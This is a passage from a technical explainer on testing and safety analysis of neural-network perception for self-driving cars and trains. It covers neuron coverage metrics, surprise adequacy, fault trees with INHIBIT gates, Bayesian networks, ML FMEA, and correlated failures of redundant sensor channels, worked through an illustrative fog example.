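| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the clear image covers A and B, for 50% coverage. The night image covers C and D and brings coverage to 100%. The fog image covers nothing, so a tester could leave it out and still report full coverage. With a threshold of 0.85, all three images together would cover only A and C. Real activations in fog may be stronger than these, but the definition allows full coverage without any foggy images.

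Coverage also depends on the network. Pei and colleagues ran the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits through three networks and measured coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

### Finer measures

DeepGauge, a set of measures that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes more account of how strongly each neuron responds. One of them, *k-multisection coverage*, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If each range in the example runs from 0 to 1 and k is 4, there are 16 sections. The clear and night images reach eight of them, and the fog image reaches two more. The fog image therefore raises the score, but another clear image could reach the same two sections, so the tester could not tell from the score whether the tests included fog.

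*Neuron-boundary coverage* counts the neurons whose activations go above or below their training range during testing. An activation outside the range may come from a new condition or from a corrupted image. Fog that weakens every response could leave all the activations inside their ranges, as in the example.

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues adapt MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. For each pair, their sign-sign coverage requires two inputs. Changing from one input to the other must switch the first neuron on or off while the rest of its layer keeps its state, and the second neuron must switch as a result. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million such pairs. In the landing-gear warning described earlier, a tester knows what each condition means and whether the warning should sound. But there is no requirement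 for what one neuron should do when another switches, so a tester cannot tell whether the change is correct.

According to *NPC* (2022), which proposes a measure based on paths through the network, coverage measures that are too coarse miss parts of the network's decision logic, while those that are too fine require a huge number of test inputs.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim and Feldt (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare each test input with the training data instead of counting neurons. They record the network's activations for that input as a list of numbers, called a trace, and measure the trace's distance from those of training inputs. In their view, a good test input is surprising, but not excessively so.

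One version estimates how likely the trace is, given the training traces. Another, for classifiers, divides two distances:

surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the class the network predicts, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class.

Suppose a network labels patches of an image as "pedestrian" or "background". If it correctly labels a pedestrian in an unusual costume, a might be 4 and b might be 5, for a surprise of 0.8. In dense fog, a patch with a pedestrian may look like empty road, so the network labels it "background", and the nearest background trace is close by. With a = 1 and b = 5, the surprise is only 0.2, even though the network failed to detect the pedestrian. Surprise can therefore be low for the silent failures that testers most need to find.

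Testers turn surprise into a coverage measure by dividing its range into buckets and counting those that contain at least one test input. An image with fog and one with glare can have the same surprise value and so fall into the same bucket.

### The original claims

DeepXplore generates its own test inputs. It takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually alters an image until one network's output differs from the others', while also trying to activate neurons that earlier inputs left inactive. If the outputs differ, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image.

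Pei and colleagues reported that DeepXplore found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

DeepTest (2018) used neuron coverage to choose image transformations for testing steering networks. DeepGauge found that its coverage measures tended to rise when testers added adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that mislead a network. This does not show that raising coverage will find more errors.

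### Does higher coverage find more errors?

There is little evidence that measuring coverage inside a neural network reveals untested conditions, at least for measures that count neuron outputs. Even Pei and colleagues' own experiment is evidence against it. They ran DeepXplore three times from 2,000 digit images, with and without the goal of activating new neurons. Adding that goal raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. They argued that the number of disagreements alone is a poor measure, because a tool can produce many slightly different versions of one error.

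Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, proposed another explanation for the early successes. In preliminary experiments, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, whereas natural images were sparse. They concluded that the tools probably found errors by searching for adversarial examples, not by reaching high coverage.

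The largest of the early critical studies is *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, in which Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They used eight networks for recognising digits, recognising objects and steering cars. Two standard algorithms altered the images to cause errors, and an added term in each algorithm rewarded more evenly spread activations, which raised neuron coverage. The study then correlated coverage with the share of images that caused an error. With eight networks, two algorithms and four thresholds, there were 64 results:

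- Two showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more).
- 33 showed a negative correlation.
- 58% showed only a weak correlation, in either direction.

The results show no consistent relationship, but they don't prove that coverage does harm. The added term competed with the search for errors. As its weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, so a test suite that reached high coverage in another way might have found more errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they "do not claim that NC is useless", but they warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation.

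Other studies also report negative results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-guided tool. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not rise with it. The tool was also less effective than a standard adversarial attack.

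Surprise-based measures may be better at revealing errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, reports evidence that surprise coverage correlates with error detection while measures of neuron output do not. It still lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

Most of this evidence concerns adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a review of a newer measure, that researchers have rarely evaluated coverage against other kinds of error, such as ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. A pedestrian in fog is that kind of input, so the early successes and later failures are weak evidence of how well coverage would find such errors.

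### Does it find more varied errors?

The evidence for this claim is somewhat better, but its strength depends on what "varied" means. In the three DeepXplore runs, the goal of activating new neurons increased diversity by 7% to 30%. Pei and colleagues defined diversity as the average change in pixel values between an original image and the altered versions that caused disagreement. A large change in brightness would score highly even if every altered image exposed the same weakness.

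Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage made a network's predictions more evenly spread across classes. The correlation was strongly positive in 3 of 64 results and negative in 21. Searching for higher coverage pushed images towards the classes that activate more neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares six measures, including a form of MC/DC, on networks such as one for guiding taxiing aircraft. It concludes that many are not sensitive to functional diversity in the test inputs.

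Kim and colleagues show that the answer depends heavily on how coverage is defined. They applied a method that groups images by their features and counts how many groups a test set reaches. By that measure, 40 images, one from each group, were as diverse as the full test set of 10,000. A few foggy images could easily be grouped with other grey scenes, and the 40 images might then include none of them.

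### Does it show that a condition has been tested?

The evidence does not show that measuring coverage inside a neural network reveals untested conditions, and the DeepXplore paper contains a counterexample. Starting from 12 road images and changing only the lighting, the tool reached 100% neuron coverage on three steering networks in about 10 to 12 seconds each. This figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are hard to activate. The tests reached this coverage without any foggy images, unless one of the 12 originals showed fog.

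Full coverage is especially uninformative about conditions that were missing from the training data. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may only mean that a test set shares the training set's biases. If the training images contained no fog, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to it, so tests without fog could still activate every neuron. Code coverage likewise cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement.

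Neuron coverage also doesn't depend on whether the output is correct. If the example detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the image still counts towards coverage. In aviation software, by contrast, code counts as exercised only if the test also checks its behaviour against the requirement.

Pei and colleagues showed that activations carry some information about what an image contains. In a network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, compared with 46 for two different digits. Fog might also affect which neurons are active. A tester could check by removing all the foggy images from a test set and comparing the drop in coverage with the drop from removing the same number of clear images. A larger drop for fog would show that the measure responds to that condition in that network, but the tester needs labelled foggy images to run the experiment.

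### Ranking and selecting test inputs

Defenders reply that activation-based measures can be useful even without a set percentage at which testing can stop. Yuan and colleagues take this position on Neural Coverage (NLC), which they invented and Kim and colleagues reviewed. NLC measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how they vary together. It has no maximum, and Yuan and colleagues advise developers to make it as high as possible.

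Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could guide test generation or help compare test sets, but found problems even with those uses. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent such drops by ignoring inputs that do not raise the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

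A more modest use is to select inputs for people to label. Suppose a fleet has collected 100,000 images, 1% of them in fog at night, and the team can label only 1,000. A random sample would contain about 10 of the foggy night images. If a surprise score made those images five times as likely to be selected, the team would have about 50. Someone could then notice what they have in common and add fog at night to the list of conditions.

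Whether surprise adequacy is practical depends on the size of the dataset. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras, compared it with other measures and chose a different one, partly because its calculations did not scale to the company's data. The scores also depend on the network's internal structure, so a team has to recalculate them after retraining. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend combining such measures with others that do not depend on the network, such as coverage of external conditions.

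The team could not estimate the miss rate in fog from the selected images. The 50 foggy images would have been selected because their activations were unusual, so the detector might miss more than its true 20% of the pedestrians in them. It might also miss fewer, if the worst cases look like empty road and score low. The team would need a separate sample of foggy encounters, chosen without regard to the network's activations.

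## How does a fault tree represent a failure that occurs only under some conditions?

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down through AND and OR gates to its basic causes, to work out how failures of individual parts can lead to an accident. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian in fog, for example, the danger depends on whether another part of the car compensates. A fault tree can represent a failure that depends on fog only if the analyst draws fog as a separate part of the tree.

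### Gates, cut sets and probabilities

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event, such as "vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian". The analyst asks what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes. Each branch ends in a basic event, or leaf, which the analyst does not break down further. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends analysing failure instead of success, because people agree more easily on what counts as a failure and because a few trees can cover a complex system. Three trees, including one for accidental ignition of the motor, were enough for the Minuteman missile.

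The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. If the inputs are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose a car has two brake circuits, and each fails with a probability of 0.1%. If stopping the car requires both circuits, an OR gate gives a probability of just under 0.2% that the car cannot stop. If one circuit is enough, an AND gate gives a probability of one in a million. For small probabilities, the OR result is close to the sum of the inputs.

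A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event but would not if any one were removed. If the car can stop with one brake circuit but both circuits depend on a single pedal sensor, one minimal cut set is the failure of the sensor and the other is the failure of both circuits. The sensor is therefore a single point of failure. Analysts can find cut sets before they have probabilities for any of the events.

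### Why a learned component fits badly

An engineer can test many pump seals, estimate the rate λ at which they wear out and fail, and calculate the probability that one fails within a time t as 1 − e^(−λt). A neural network, like other software, does not wear out. Pai explains that a network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. Chance enters only through the images that the camera captures. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. Like the sum over cells in the Liverpool reliability model, this probability depends on the environment as well as the network, so a fault-tree leaf that uses it is valid only for a particular mix of conditions.

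A fault tree that includes a failure probability for a learned component also departs from normal practice in aviation, where software guidelines avoid such probabilities.

A network's failures are also hard to divide into independent parts. An analyst can split "pump fails" into a failed motor, a failed seal and a loss of power, but the layers of a network work together on every output, so analysts tend to divide its failures by symptom instead. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025), for example, uses separate leaves for undetected objects, misclassified objects, low confidence scores and edge cases. One pedestrian in fog could belong to several of these, because a low score can cause the system to discard the detection and miss the person. An analyst who treats these overlapping symptoms as independent can count the same failure more than once.

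### One leaf or three

The table lists the four basic events of a small fault tree for "vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian", which are joined by a single OR gate. The tree uses the illustrative detector, and the other probabilities are also invented. Each probability is for one encounter with a pedestrian in the car's path.

| Basic event (illustrative) | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
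| Camera sends no usable image | 0.001% |
| Detector misses the pedestrian | 0.359% |
| Braking software ignores a reported pedestrian | 0.01% |
| Brakes do not respond | 0.001% |
| **Top event** | **0.371%** |

The detector accounts for 97% of the total, so an analyst reading the tree would rightly focus on it. But a leaf with the average miss rate doesn't show that fog is the main problem.

The analyst can show this by replacing the leaf with three branches, each with an INHIBIT gate. An INHIBIT gate has one input event and one condition, and its output occurs only if the event happens while the condition holds. The probability of the output is the probability of the condition multiplied by the probability of the event under that condition.

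| Branch (illustrative) | Probability of condition | Miss rate under condition | Gate output | Share of top event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 0.1% | 0.084% | 23% |
| Ordinary night | 15% | 0.5% | 0.075% | 20% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 20% | 0.200% | 54% |
| Other three basic events | – | – | 0.012% | 3% |
| **Top event** | | | **0.371%** | **100%** |

The top event is as likely as before, but the tree now shows that fog at night is the largest contributor. The analyst can also compare remedies. Halving the miss rate in fog would lower the probability of the top event to 0.271%, while eliminating every miss in clear weather would lower it only to 0.287%. Setting the fog condition to "true" gives the top event a probability of 20% for a drive in fog at night, which the developer can compare with a separate limit for that condition.

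The miss rate in each branch has to be the rate under that branch's condition. An analyst who used an AND gate to combine "fog at night" with the average miss rate would get 1% × 0.359%, or about 0.0036%. This is 56 times too low, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that fog and misses are independent.

Ranking cut sets by size can also mislead. Brake failure is a single point of failure, whereas the fog branch needs both fog and a miss. An analyst who prioritized the smallest cut sets would therefore put brake failure first, although it is 200 times less likely than the fog branch. Fog is a normal part of the environment, so it should not count as a second safeguard that has to fail.

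The two probabilities in a branch may come from different companies. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests a lidar detector separately in each condition and leaves the vehicle manufacturer to supply how often each condition occurs. Testers can then record far more fog than a car would normally encounter without distorting the tree, because the tree uses the manufacturer's figure for how often fog occurs.

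### Component Fault and Deficiency Trees

A single fault tree for a whole car soon becomes too large to manage. Component fault trees divide it into smaller trees, one for each component, and connect them the way the components are connected. For example, if the camera can send a blurred image, that failure is an output of the camera's tree and an input to the detector's tree. Teams can build the trees separately and reuse them in other projects.

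Marc Zeller of Siemens extended this method to functional insufficiencies. In a Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT), a component can have deficiencies as well as faults, and measures that mitigate either. A deficiency combines a functional insufficiency with its triggering condition. The US patent *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024) gives an example in which an OR gate joins an internal hardware failure to a deficiency of the machine-learning algorithm. An AND gate then joins the result to a runtime check, so the hazard spreads beyond the component only if something goes wrong inside it and the check fails to catch it.

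Siemens tried the method on a self-driving toy vehicle. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes a rover that a person steers by remote control. It has distance sensors and a front camera that feeds images to a neural network. When the rover detects an obstacle, it brakes or slows down, overriding the driver if necessary.

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller reports a safety analysis of two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. The team added a CFDT element for every component from the sensors to the actuators, in the same software model that the system's designers used. It then calculated the minimal cut sets to find combinations of failures and deficiencies that lacked adequate mitigation. Analysing both hazards is useful because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, lowering the detector's confidence threshold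 would reduce missed pedestrians but could make the rover stop for shadows.

The case study was qualitative, and Zeller presents it as evidence that the method is feasible. He lists several open problems, including whether it is always appropriate to combine an insufficiency and its triggering condition in one deficiency. For the illustrative detector, a single deficiency called "detector misses pedestrians in poor visibility" would merge ordinary night with fog and hide the difference between them. The analyst would need to define a separate deficiency for each condition or model the conditions as separate events.

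Zeller also writes that no method yet exists for quantifying deficiencies, but the patent says that analysts can assign probabilities to them and calculate the risk of a hazard with existing algorithms. Both statements can be true if analysts can do the calculation but lack a reliable source for the probabilities.

The patent also lets analysts give each measure a diagnostic coverage, the share of problems it catches. Like an average miss rate, this figure can hide a condition in which the measure catches few problems. A check that caught every miss of the illustrative detector in clear weather and on ordinary nights, but none in fog, would have a coverage of 44%. Applying 44% to every branch would wrongly reduce the fog branch from 0.2% to 0.11%.

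### Adding a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has two or more possible states and a table giving the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes earlier work that applied Bayesian networks and extended fault trees to functional insufficiencies.

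Dai and Kantarci, at the University of Ottawa, convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each leaf becomes a variable with the same probability as before, and each gate becomes a table of zeros and ones. For an OR gate, the table gives a probability of 0 if every input is absent and 1 otherwise. At this stage the network gives the same result as the tree, but the analyst can now add three things that an ordinary tree cannot express well:

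- **Several states.** One weather variable for the illustrative detector can be clear, ordinary night or fog at night. The states automatically exclude one another, whereas the OR formula treats the three branches as independent. The difference is tiny here (0.3586% instead of 0.359%), but it grows with the probabilities.
- **Shared causes.** One weather variable can affect several parts of the car, such as two sensors that both perform worse in the same fog. The ordinary AND formula would treat their failures as independent.
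- **Reasoning from effect to cause.** If the illustrative detector has missed a pedestrian, the network raises the probability of fog at night from 1% to 56%. An analyst can get this figure from a simple tree by division, but that becomes difficult once causes interact.

Dai and Kantarci applied the method to collisions of a self-driving car. They set the total failure rate at 100 FIT, or 100 failures per billion hours, which is the ISO 26262 hardware target for ASIL B. They then randomly assigned rates to the basic events, keeping the total within this limit. After the Bayesian calculation, perception contributed the most, at 46.06 FIT.

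This is weak evidence that perception causes the most collisions. Eighteen of the basic events can each cause a collision on their own, at rates between 4.41 and 6.56 FIT. Perception has eight of these events, more than any other part of the system, and their rates add up to exactly 46.06 FIT. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how finely the analysts divided each subsystem. Weather is also one of the eighteen, and its rate of 4.48 FIT, taken literally, means that dangerous weather occurs about once in 25,000 years. Dai and Kantarci also report that the tree and the network both give a collision probability of 0.001, but this shows only that the conversion worked.

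A second case study, in Dai's (2025) *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, models failures of object detection. Weather can be sunny, cloudy, rainy or foggy, and occlusion (how much of an object is hidden) has four levels. Arrows lead from both variables to "failure to detect objects". The probabilities come from the literature, expert judgement, and tests of a detector on KITTI, a public driving dataset. Dai acknowledges having to rely mainly on expert assumptions or hypothetical failure rates because public data were lacking.

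When Dai sets "object detection failure" to true, the probability of adverse weather rises from 37.78% to 45.76%, and that of occlusion from 49.50% to 58.72%. Dai concludes that these are the two largest contributors. But both probabilities were already high before the failure was set to true. Adverse weather becomes only 1.2 times as likely, compared with 56 times for fog in the illustrative example.

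The underlying tree also treats bad weather as enough on its own to cause a detection failure. If that were true, Bayes' rule would put the overall probability of failure at 37.78 / 45.76, or about 83%, which is far too high for a usable detector. An INHIBIT gate would avoid this by combining the probability of bad weather with the miss rate in bad weather.

### Failure mode and effects analysis of the training pipeline

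A fault tree can show that the miss rate in fog is the main problem, but not why the network performs badly there. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from a possible failure to its effects. NASA's handbook gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. In 90% of failures, an amplifier stops conducting and the other takes over. The analysis treats the remaining 10% as critical, so the probability that a single failure disables the system is 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the figure if every failure were treated as critical.

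Manufacturers also apply FMEA to processes, such as the steps of an assembly line. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, do this for the training of a learned component. Schmitt works at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The method divides training into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and comes with a template that lists possible failures and remedies for each step. Several entries could help to explain a condition-specific failure:

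| Pipeline step | Possible failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | Data arrive late and reflect the wrong season | Specify the season, time of day and precipitation |
| Collect data | The dataset is incomplete | Include rare events and edge cases |
| Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics |
| Validate model | The test set does not represent operation | Test with real-world data |
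| Analyse feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor the data for changes |

The team rates each failure, typically from 1 to 10, for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. For a training set without foggy images, a team might choose 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which gives 400. An automatic count of foggy images could lower the detection rating to 2 and the product to 100. Occurrence means how often the pipeline produces such a dataset, so the rarity of fog does not by itself lower the score.

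The ratings are judgements, and their product is not a probability that an analyst could enter in a fault tree. A problem with much less serious consequences, rated 5, 10 and 8, would also score 400. Some of the remedies also suit the failures poorly. For instance, Schmitt and colleagues suggest documenting data transformations to remedy inadequate feature engineering, but documentation only makes such a mistake easier to find.

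They say that the method still needs a worked application to show its benefits. Until then, it is mainly useful as a checklist. NASA's handbook warns that such methods become futile if a team merely fills in forms.

### Limits of the tree

A fault tree contains only the conditions that somebody has identified. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) lists missing triggering conditions among the open problems of its own method. If the illustrative tree had no branch for reflective clothing, any misses caused by reflective strips during testing would count towards clear weather, ordinary night or fog. If nobody wore reflective strips during testing, the tree would omit such misses.

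An analyst can add a leaf for unidentified conditions and use road data to set an upper bound on its probability. If 29,956 independent, randomly sampled encounters included no unexplained miss, the zero-failure calculation described earlier would rule out a probability of 0.01% or more with 95% confidence. That result would not show the analyst which condition to look for.

The probabilities for known conditions can also be very uncertain. Suppose the 20% miss rate in fog came from only 10 misses among 50 pedestrians. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 34%, which would put the probability of the top event between 0.27% and 0.51%. Fog would still be the largest contributor at the lower end, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

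Edge Case Research proposes replacing single probabilities for learned components with histograms. Its method records how long a component operates between violations of a performance limit, samples a failure probability for each leaf, and repeats the calculation many times to obtain a distribution for the top event. The distribution shows the uncertainty, but sampling each leaf separately would ignore the correlation between leaves that tend to fail under the same conditions, such as fog.

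Ordinary fault trees also treat each event as either "failed" or "not failed", even when performance degrades gradually. NASA's handbook notes that even a valve that opens partway is difficult to model. The illustrative detector's 20% could be an average of 5% in thin fog and 35% in dense fog, and adding branches for different fog densities would capture only part of this variation. If a late detection makes the car brake half a second late, the car may still hit the pedestrian, though at a lower speed, and the analyst has to decide whether this counts as "does not brake". One solution is to build a second tree for "vehicle brakes too late".

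Retraining can change the probability of every detector leaf, whereas replacing a brake pump usually leaves the failure rates of the other parts unchanged. The hypothetical update described earlier halves the miss rate on ordinary nights but raises it in fog from 20% to 23%. In the tree with one detector leaf, the probability of the top event falls from 0.371% to 0.364%. The tree with three branches gives the same total, but it also shows that fog's share of that probability rises from 54% to 63%. The developer would see this only after testing the retrained detector again in each condition. Retraining may also create a weakness in a condition that has no branch because it previously caused no trouble.

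## When do redundant sensors and models fail together?

Redundant systems have several channels that do the same job, so that one can compensate when another fails. A channel is a complete path from sensor to decision, such as a camera and its detector. If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes when either reports one, the AND gate in a fault tree multiplies the two rates to give a combined miss rate of one in a million. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the channels fail independently, which is unlikely if the same fog affects both.

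When one cause disables several channels, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They often allow for it with a beta factor, the probability that the other channels have also failed when one has. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites data that put this factor between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware. One example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on up to 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% with realistic common-cause failures.

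### Why separately built channels fail together

Early advocates of redundant software expected programs to fail independently if separate teams wrote them without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally do not. Their model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for the same specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that such a program fails on input x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of this square, weighted by how often each input occurs:

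P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the failure probability differs between inputs, and the second step follows from its definition, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Multiplying the average failure probabilities gives only the first term, (E[θ])². Variance is never negative, so multiplication never overstates the risk in this model, and it is exact only if all inputs are equally difficult. One program's failure suggests that the input is difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

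The same formula works with operating conditions in place of inputs. Suppose a car has two cameras with separately trained detectors, and each has the illustrative detector's miss rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. Squaring the average miss rate of 0.36% predicts that both detectors will miss 13 pedestrians in a million. Averaging the squared rates across the conditions gives 405, or 31 times as many. When one detector misses a pedestrian, the other's chance of missing the same person is 11%, not the average 0.36%.

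Experiments confirm that separately written programs share failures. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs for the same task on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the results clearly ruled out independence. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of a particular system. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar test of 48 programs written by AI agents. A million test cases produced 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected under independence.

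### Channels with different weaknesses

Two channels need not find the same inputs difficult. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, published in 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs from two different development methods, A and B. Each method has its own failure probability for each input, so the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

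The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B too. If A and B have identical weaknesses, the covariance equals the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula.

The covariance is negative if the channels have opposite weaknesses. Suppose a car spends half its time driving into low sun, where its camera misses 9% of pedestrians and its radar misses 1%. It spends the other half between metal barriers whose reflections confuse the radar, and there the rates are reversed. Each channel misses 5% of pedestrians on average, so if their failures were independent, they would miss the same pedestrian 0.25% of the time. In each condition, however, the joint rate is 9% × 1% = 0.09%. The covariance is therefore −0.16%, and the pair performs better than it would if the failures were independent.

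Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They advised measuring the dependence between channels, because we can't assume that channels fail independently, or that they fail together less often than independence would predict.

### Adding lidar to the illustrative detector

The table adds a lidar channel, with invented miss rates, to the illustrative detector. Pedestrians again appear equally often in all conditions, and the car brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian.

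| Condition (illustrative) | Exposure | Camera miss rate | Lidar miss rate | Both miss | Joint misses per million pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.84 |
| Ordinary night | 15% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0005% | 0.75 |
| Fog at night | 1% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 200 |
| All conditions | 100% | 0.359% | 0.199% | 0.02% | 202 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.359% × 0.199%, or about 7 joint misses in a million. Multiplying the rates within each condition and then averaging gives about 202 in a million, 28 times as many. Almost all of these joint misses happen in fog. The lidar is still worth having because it makes misses 18 times rarer than with the camera alone, but a developer who multiplied the averages would claim it makes them about 500 times rarer.

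A single beta factor would not describe this pair well. Overall, the lidar misses 5.6% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, but this share is 10% in fog and 0.1% in clear weather. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that one correlation coefficient could represent a dependence that varies with the input.

If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it braked only when both channels agreed, it would miss every pedestrian that either channel missed. In fog at night that would be 28% of pedestrians, more than the camera alone misses.

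The figure of 202 still assumes the channels fail independently within each condition. Suppose the camera's 20% miss rate in fog is the average of 5% in thin fog and 35% in dense fog, as in the earlier example, and the lidar's 10% is the average of 2% and 18%. If thin and dense fog are equally common, the joint miss rate in fog rises from 2% to 3.2%, and the total rises from 202 to 322 in a million. In the worst case, the camera would miss everyone the lidar missed, for a total of 1,990 in a million.

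### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, relied on independence in a much larger calculation. They estimated how often a camera-based system on driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h would report a clear track when there was an obstacle. They took 10⁻⁷ per hour as the highest tolerable rate.

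Each module in the design has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The system has three of these modules, and a second voter stops the train unless all three agree.

The team used a fault tree to identify how one module could fail, then modelled its behaviour step by step to calculate the probability of a miss. The main result can be reproduced by multiplication:

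1. Each channel is assumed to miss 4% of obstacles.
2. Both channels in a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
4. Obstacles or degraded images are assumed to occur twice a day. Multiplying by 2/24 gives a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times below the limit.

A single module's hazard rate would be far above the limit, so the safety claim depends on all six channels failing independently. The paper gives the single-module rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the stated inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

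Separate hardware is a good reason to expect independent hardware faults, but it does not make the image processing independent. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module base their decisions on the same pixels, but they do not report a result. Passing the test would be weak evidence that the channels fail independently, because they could rely on different pixels and still both fail when the image lacks contrast.

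They acknowledge that fog, snow and sandstorms could affect both cameras, but set this problem aside because they expect at least one channel to recognise the corrupted images, which would stop the train. That is plausible when fog hides everything, but in thinner fog an image may look usable even though the obstacle is too faint to detect.

A small change to the assumptions would raise the hazard rate to 10,000 times the published result. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in thin fog that no channel flags as a problem, and each channel misses 40% of them. If each channel misses 3.6% of the other obstacles, its average miss rate is still 4%. But all six channels would miss an obstacle in fog with probability 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, even if their misses were independent within that condition. The hazard rate would be 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 34 times the limit.

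Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the system could not be certified under the existing railway standards alone. They propose using UL 4600.

### Shared errors between neural networks

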